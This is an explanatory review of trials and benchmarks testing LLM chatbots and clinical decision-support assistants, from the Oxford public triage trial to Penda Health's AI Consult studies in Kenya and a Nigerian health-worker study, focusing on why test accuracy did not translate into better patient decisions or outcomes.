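Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people with these decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on whether it called for self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. These lists and the first three doctors' decisions about care formed the reference standard.

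Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants imagined they were the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose where to seek care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

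The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They counted an answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
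| Model alone chooses the right place for care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. More than 40% of the control group named one, according to Science News. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a statistically significant difference.

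Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed in it matched, so a longer list had a better chance of being right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since the same rule applied to both.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right place to seek care. No chatbot group chose correctly in more than 44.2% of cases, and the rate across the trial was about 43%, compared with 20% for guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

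On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for identifying what might be wrong, but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more for a patient's safety.

The models' own errors also limited the results on where to seek care. Even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56% of the time, and working with a participant lowered accuracy by about 13 more points. When naming conditions, the models were about 95% accurate on their own, but working with a participant lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

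### Where the information was lost

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask for such details because patients often don't know which ones matter.

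The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Two others wrote mainly about a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and also recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

In one striking case, two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one of them to seek emergency care. It suggested that the other might have a migraine and should lie down in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

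The two messages differed in one medically important way. The person who got the right advice had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", while the other did not say that the pain began suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o's different advice had some medical basis. But a doctor who heard the second description would have asked how the headache began. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so resting at home was dangerous advice even if the onset wasn't sudden.

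More information was lost after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chats, but about half of the participants who saw one left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named, 39% were on the list, so participants chose only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

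Using a chatbot also seems to have made some people think more highly of it than their results justified. Compared with the control group, people who had used GPT-4o more often said they would recommend LLMs to family or friends with a medical question.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They first selected 236 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, that covered the same conditions. For every scenario, all three models scored higher on the exam questions than their users did at identifying conditions in the trial. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

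The exam scores also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. This evidence is weaker because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage), so one lucky answer could change a score considerably. But more questions would not have made the exam a test of conversation, because an exam question supplies the important facts and the model's choice is the final answer.

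Simulated patients seem closer to real use, but they did not reproduce the real participants' results. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right place for care in 57.3%. The models working alone chose the right place in 56.3%, so the simulation showed almost none of the loss seen with real people.

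The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing where to seek care. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients' choices of care also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

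One likely reason is that LLMs play patients who are more capable than real ones. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) tested several models in this role and found that their replies tended to be polite, structured and medically coherent, and lacked the emotional swings and odd phrasing of real patients. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge also doesn't remove what it learned in training, so it could still have used that knowledge to decide which symptoms to report and which suggestion to accept.

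### Dividing the gap into steps

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use lowered accuracy. The analysis starts with the models' score on the full scenarios and changes one condition at a time.

| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
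|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – |
| The model's answer to a single message from a participant | 83% | 12 |
| The model's answer in a full conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

In the first step, participants describe the problem instead of doctors. They leave out or garble details that the doctors had included, but the models can often still name a relevant condition. The second step replaces the single message with a conversation, which lowers the score because people in a chat often ask narrow questions. Some participants in the trial asked questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which invites a reply about stress instead of a list of possible causes. In the last step, the participant makes the final decision instead of the model.

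Raman and colleagues call the first two differences task assumptions, because researchers can test them with records of conversations alone. The last is an outcome assumption, which researchers can test only by observing what people decide. By this account, a benchmark built from real conversations could have exposed about 31 points of the gap but not the other 30. Raman and colleagues also propose "BenchmarkCards", documents in which a benchmark's designers would state such assumptions.

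The size of each drop in accuracy depends on the order in which researchers make the changes. Suppose they had started by having a doctor who knew the whole case chat with the model. Accuracy might have fallen only from 95% to 90%, because the doctor would have mentioned everything important. Replacing the doctor with a member of the public might then have lowered it to 64%. The conversation would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the participants' descriptions for 26 instead of 12. The total drop would still be 31 points.

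That total is fixed only if the participant's decision comes last. If people had read the model's answer to the full scenario before deciding, they might have ignored fewer correct suggestions, because the answer would have been better. The roughly equal split between task and outcome therefore also depends partly on the order. Raman and colleagues describe their figures as approximate and warn that they may not apply to other studies.

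The trial's own figures for how often a model mentioned a relevant condition in a chat were 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2%, an average of 69%. All three are above 64%, so the two teams probably scored the chats somewhat differently. Using 69% instead would put the loss before the participant's decision at about 26 points and the loss after it at about 35. With either figure, if every participant had repeated the model's correct suggestion, the participants' average score would have about doubled but still been far below 95%.

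### How far the trial applies to real patients and current models

None of the participants was ill, so they read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and they had to sort through irrelevant details in the text. Someone with real chest pain knows where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario does not cover. Each participant also received £2.25 regardless of the advice they followed, so they had less reason to persist than someone worried about their own health. Real patients might therefore do better, but they may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to describe their symptoms clearly.

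The comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute scores because the control group had the same scenarios and pay. However, acting out a scenario may be harder with a chatbot than with a search engine. A participant can type the main symptoms into a search engine and read a full NHS page, whereas a chatbot depends on the participant to keep supplying details.

All three models are now several generations old. They already scored 95% at naming conditions when given full information, so better medical knowledge alone could not have closed much of the gap on that task. They had more room to improve at choosing where people should seek care. Newer models might also ask better questions, make fewer wrong suggestions or explain more clearly which suggestion matters most.

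### Tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

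That figure comes from only two medical problems, each written once with test results and once without. ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health recognised them in all 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. The asthma result is still a serious failure, but the study can't show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

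It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that needed only home care, though it never recommended an emergency department for these cases.

The study found that ChatGPT Health responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. When a 27-year-old patient described thinking about taking a lot of pills, the product showed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger, the banner never appeared.

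In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argued that the test's format had affected its results. The original prompt required a single-letter answer and prohibited follow-up questions. The team presented the same cases in different ways to six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

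| Format for the four emergency cases | Responses that underestimated the urgency |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |

The team used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On that version, ChatGPT Health had underestimated one of the four emergencies. That makes 25% a fairer comparison with the newer models than 52%, though a rate based on four answers is very rough.

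The effect of format was not consistent. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the team had written, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but never chose the matching letter. With the original cases, free answers scored worse. All the free answers that underestimated an emergency recommended same-day care, which the four-level scale could only record as "within 24–48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared. Such advice may be reasonable, but it works only if the patient checks for the sign and acts on it. Neither study included patients.

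Another test without patients found that chatbots were too cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but gave the right level of urgency in only 43% of cases overall, mostly because it rated milder ones as more urgent than they were. GPT-4o, the older model from the Oxford trial, also recognised all 28 emergencies and was right in 42% of cases overall.

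### Newer systems with real users

Google has tested several newer systems on people with their own health problems. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients at a Boston clinic who chatted with a system called AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A supervising doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be around 3%. Eight weeks later, the diagnosis in the patient's record matched one on AMIE's list in 90% of cases.

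These are encouraging results from real patients, but the setting was much safer than someone's home. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the study excluded mental health problems, and the supervisor corrected any errors after the chat. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers used to score AMIE. The study had no control group, and every patient was going to see a doctor anyway, so it did not test whether AMIE helps people decide when to seek care.

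*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested a possible remedy for the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were instructed to gather more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. It made little difference whether they used standard questions from medical training or chose their own. The correct diagnosis was among the top five suggestions 78% of the time with the standard questions and 72% without them.

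This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by interviewing the user. But the 72% and 78% measure what the chatbot suggested. The closest Oxford figures are therefore the 66% to 73% for conditions mentioned in a chat, not the 34% for conditions users named themselves. Even those are not directly comparable, because SymptomAI could offer five diagnoses and the Oxford chatbots suggested about two. Breda and colleagues did not test whether users picked the right diagnosis from the list or sought the right care.

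SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions, so the comparison leaves out much of what they do in a consultation. The accuracy figures are based on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Some had been diagnosed before the chat and may have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind, which would have made the chatbot's task easier.

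Instructions also made a difference when people used chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in the Google Health app that ran on the same model. One had only minimal instructions. The other asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions. The analysis covered 802 people. Among those who answered a survey straight afterwards, 74% of the second chatbot's users felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57% of the first's. Doctors who did not know how the study worked rated 67% of the second chatbot's sessions as comprehensive, compared with 51% of the first's.

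The doctors' ratings of a session did not correlate significantly with the user's own, so a company that measured only user satisfaction could miss problems that a doctor would notice; in the Oxford trial, too, users thought well of GPT-4o but did not make better decisions with it. The comparison between the two chatbots is also weaker than a randomised design would normally allow, because the researchers excluded conversations that were empty, off topic or started from the wrong part of the app. This left 46% of the second chatbot's conversations but only 37% of the first's, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start.

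Two weeks later, Tan and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen a doctor and used their questions, but got answers for only 95 of the 866 conversations. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether either one prepares people better than a search engine or a printed list of questions.

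## AI assistants for clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Many people in the Oxford chatbot trial left out important symptoms. Health workers can take a medical history and examine the patient, so an LLM that advises them should get better information. It might help most where doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care.

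*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases from Kenya. Doctors rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. Written cases supply the facts, as exam questions do, but other studies in Kenya and Nigeria have tested LLM advice on real patients.

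### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2024 it added an LLM assistant called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, clinical officers pressed a button to ask for advice, and they did so in 47% of consultations between July and September that year.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but the clinical officers changed their notes in only 38%. The reviewers considered some of the advice harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of these (58%), the officer's final notes included at least part of the harmful advice, even though officers changed their notes less often than that overall. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

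The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs without the officer pressing a button. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. Red opens a warning about a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the warning before continuing but does not have to follow it. Penda adjusted the criteria for red warnings to limit alert fatigue.

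### Fewer errors in the notes

Staff from Penda and OpenAI evaluated this version in an OpenAI-funded study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025.

To count errors, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool. They never met the patients, so they had to judge the care from the clinicians' notes.

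The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. They cover March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
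| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. AI Consult points out what is missing from the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician asked about a patient's allergies but did not write down the answer, a reviewer could count that as an error. But longer notes cannot easily explain all of the improvement, because the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate medicines.

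The reviewers often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between two groups, so it does not explain the improvement. But it does mean that another doctor would often have accepted what a reviewer marked as an error.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers had found treatment errors in around half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better, so most of these errors did not prevent a quick recovery.

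The calls also showed that measures based on patients' behaviour can mislead. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

### The randomised trial

The main outcome of the next study was patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in running the trial.

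The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

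Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour using it, most likely because the two groups of officers had different shares of their patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's patients and 13% of the comparison group's. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with more patients there will look worse.

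In the following invented example, the tool prevents a fifth of the failures at each of two clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, failures | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, failures | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics, failures | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, and it was also the trial's main analysis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that this was an adjusted figure or that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

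The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker support for the tool than it seems.

If treatment would fail in 20 of every 1,000 patients without the tool, the confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer failures to 2 more. A second analysis by Agweyu and colleagues gave a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial is therefore consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The main interval excludes a halving of the odds, which is roughly the effect the researchers designed the trial to detect.

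The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, matching the 2% the researchers had planned for, but their plan was optimistic about the size of the benefit. The paper instead says that the result was less precise because failures were rarer than expected.

### Better notes but similar prescriptions

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan and 68% higher odds of recording a thorough note. All three differences were statistically significant.

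The researchers found no such improvement in specific treatments. Among patients with a fever, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The panel judged antibiotic use correct in 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. Six of 30 antimalarial prescriptions in the AI group went to patients without a positive malaria test, compared with 7 of 29 in the other group. These comparisons involve few patients, so they could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

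Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the AI group after adjustment, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

Officers' responses to the warnings may partly explain this. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. Even if all 195 were among those 918, officers fully followed only 21% of the sound advice. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

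Penda had faced this problem in the earlier study. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning still unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how they compared with others, and the share fell to 20% among those with the tool. The randomised trial tested the tool as a clinic might ordinarily use it, with no added incentives to follow the advice, so its results may understate what the tool could do with more support.

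### How few failures a tool can prevent

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and treatment would fail for 20. Better decisions could prevent 10 of these failures. The other 10 patients have illnesses that would persist anyway or don't take their medicine. The tool detects the problem in 8 of the 10 preventable cases, the clinician acts on its advice in 4 of those, and the new treatment works in 3. The tool detects 80% of avoidable failures but reduces the failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.7%.

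Detecting that difference would take roughly 100,000 patients under the statistical assumptions Agweyu and colleagues used to plan their trial, which had fewer than 10,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial's plan assumed that the tool would halve the failure rate. In this example, the tool would have to prevent all 10 avoidable failures to do that. If officers acted on every correct warning instead of half of them, the tool would prevent 6, still too small an effect for the trial to detect reliably.

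### Checking the advice against patients in Nigeria

In the Kenyan studies, reviewers judged the diagnoses and plans from the written record alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, and also had a doctor see the same patients.

A health worker first saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then received comments from an LLM and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient. The doctor later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one the LLM had influenced. Neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study measured the quality of decisions, not recovery.

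After receiving the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found errors in about 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Because of a software error early in the study, these ratings cover only the roughly 450 patients for whom the order of the two plans was properly random.

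Three academic physicians then reviewed the records of 59 patients, including the doctor's notes and test results. They were more impressed with the revised plans.

| Change after LLM advice, in percentage points | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | Clinic doctors, same 59 patients | Clinic doctors, about 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any treatment error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
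| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |

Only the academic reviewers' results were statistically significant. The researchers picked the 59 patients because the clinic doctors thought either that the original plan was especially harmful or that the revision had changed the harm a lot, so the first column doesn't measure how much the advice improves an average plan. The two groups of doctors also nearly agreed on long-term harm.

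Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The LLM often led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers valued this more than the clinic doctors did. The clinic's instructions to the LLM described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. The academic reviewers may have given more weight to future strokes and heart attacks, while the clinic doctors may have doubted that patients who came about something else would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

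Laboratory test results do not depend on a doctor's priorities. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, then checked whether the health workers' plans had included the right tests. They restricted the urine test to women and girls aged seven or older, and the anaemia test to adults.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
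|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, the health worker's original plan included the test | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| The revised plan included it | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| The clinic doctor's plan included it | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients with a negative result or no symptoms | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Of these, the original plan included the test | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| The revised plan included it | 278 | 38 | 60 |
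| The clinic doctor's plan included it | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia, nearly all in people who turned out not to have the condition. It led health workers to find one more urinary infection and one more case of anaemia, but one fewer case of malaria. They missed the malaria case because one health worker misunderstood the LLM's advice to make sure the test was positive before treating, and instead deleted the test and kept the drug. The advice made no significant difference to whether patients with these three conditions would have received the right treatment.

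The clinic doctors missed 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of good care. But the LLM did not make up for what they missed.

Abaluck and colleagues also used another LLM to classify the assistant's advice. On average, the assistant suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

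Poor information was part of the problem. The LLM's suggestions about tests improved when the researchers gave it the clinic doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

### Two readings of the results

The results may mean that these tools improve records without helping patients. In both countries, reviewers who relied on records saw clear gains, but the prescriptions, laboratory results and clinic doctors' ratings showed little or no improvement. Note quality may be an especially poor proxy outcome for a tool that reads notes and suggests what to add to them.

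Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes very little.

The Kenyan trial may instead have been too small and too short to show a benefit. Its best estimate was four or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. At $0.04 per patient, the model would cost about $9 for each failure prevented, which would be excellent value if the effect were real. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

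A tool can help a few patients greatly without changing the average outcome much. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect, which Njeri said she would have missed without the alert.

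The comparison group in Kenya may also have been giving unusually good care. Penda had already raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% with an older, rule-based system. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used the first version of AI Consult and may have learned from it. Clinics with weaker care might gain more from the tool.

The argument about short follow-up is less convincing for the conditions the trial measured. Later benefits would have to come from some change in care during the visit, and officers with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure (4.7% of adults, against 5.5% without it) or start treatment more often. The argument about size is stronger, because the trial's results make a large short-term benefit unlikely in clinics like Penda's but are consistent with either a small benefit or none. The Nigerian results make a small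 benefit somewhat less plausible, although they come from a different tool, less-trained staff and mostly patients whom the health workers would have referred to a doctor.

### Assistants in hospitals

Serious outcomes are more common in hospitals, so a benefit should be easier to detect there. But hospital doctors may not use the advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, an assistant built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The hospital introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less during the pilot.

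A Dutch emergency department ran a randomised trial of a simpler machine-learning score that uses age, sex and blood tests to predict the risk of death. According to the medical education site ReachMD, 1,303 patients took part and 6.9% died within 31 days. Doctors saw the score only after making a preliminary plan, and they rarely changed the plan. Admissions and length of stay were similar in both groups.

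Assistants that handle paperwork have been better received. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 people at a European university hospital used an LLM assistant over five months, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. These figures show that staff found the assistant useful, but they do not show whether patients did better.

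Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that AI drafts were better than doctors' summaries and reduced safety risks. Document quality is a more direct measure in this trial than in the Kenyan studies because the next doctor relies on the summary to continue the patient's treatment.

Trials are also moving into more specialised care. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-assisted care with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions. Another group has registered a 1,000-patient study of ChatGPT-5 in critical care, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, which had not started recruiting in May 2026. If 20% of such patients died under ordinary care, a randomised trial of that size could reliably detect a fall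 to about 13%, but it could easily miss a smaller fall that would still save many lives.

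## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All seven cases began with a test of how often a system was right on stored images, old records or written case descriptions. The failures that followed occurred at different steps between the system's input and the patient's health.

| Case | What the test measured | What happened in use | Step that failed | Cheapest study that would have shown it | Did a later version fix it? |
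|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in Thailand | Accuracy on readable stored photographs | The system rejected over a fifth of images | Usable input | A week of photographs from working clinics, counting rejections | Partly. Specialists read rejected images, but rejections stayed common |
| Epic's sepsis alerts | Prediction of billed sepsis from hospital records | The model missed two-thirds of cases | Correct output | Rescoring old records using only data from before doctors suspected sepsis | Mostly. Accuracy rose, but most alerts are still false |
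| Skin classifiers and apps | Accuracy on selected images, mostly of light skin | Classifiers did worse on phone photographs; a free app led to more visits for harmless spots | Correct output | Scoring on a few hundred biopsy-proven phone photographs | Partly. Extra training closed the skin-tone gap on photographs from the same clinics |
| Chest X-ray models | Accuracy on X-rays pooled from different sources | Accuracy fell at other hospitals; few models reached patients | Correct output | Scoring each hospital's patients separately | In experiments, where balancing disease rates weakened the shortcut |
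| First mammography software | Whether the software marked known cancers | Radiologists became no more accurate | A better decision | A reader study that counted false alarms at real cancer rates | Yes. Newer software with a new division of work found more cancers |
| Chatbots for the public | Answers to complete written cases | In a trial, users did no better than people without a chatbot | Usable input and a better decision | A few dozen conversations with ordinary people | Unknown. Chatbots that ask questions suggest better diagnoses, but users' decisions are untested |
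| Assistants for clinicians | Doctors' ratings of written answers and notes | Notes improved, with no clear effect on recovery | A better decision | Checking prescriptions and test orders as well as notes | Not yet |

The low-cost studies are easier to identify in hindsight. But none of them is a randomised trial, and researchers eventually ran something close to most of them. The Oxford team, for example, learned where its chatbot users lost information by reading 30 conversations.

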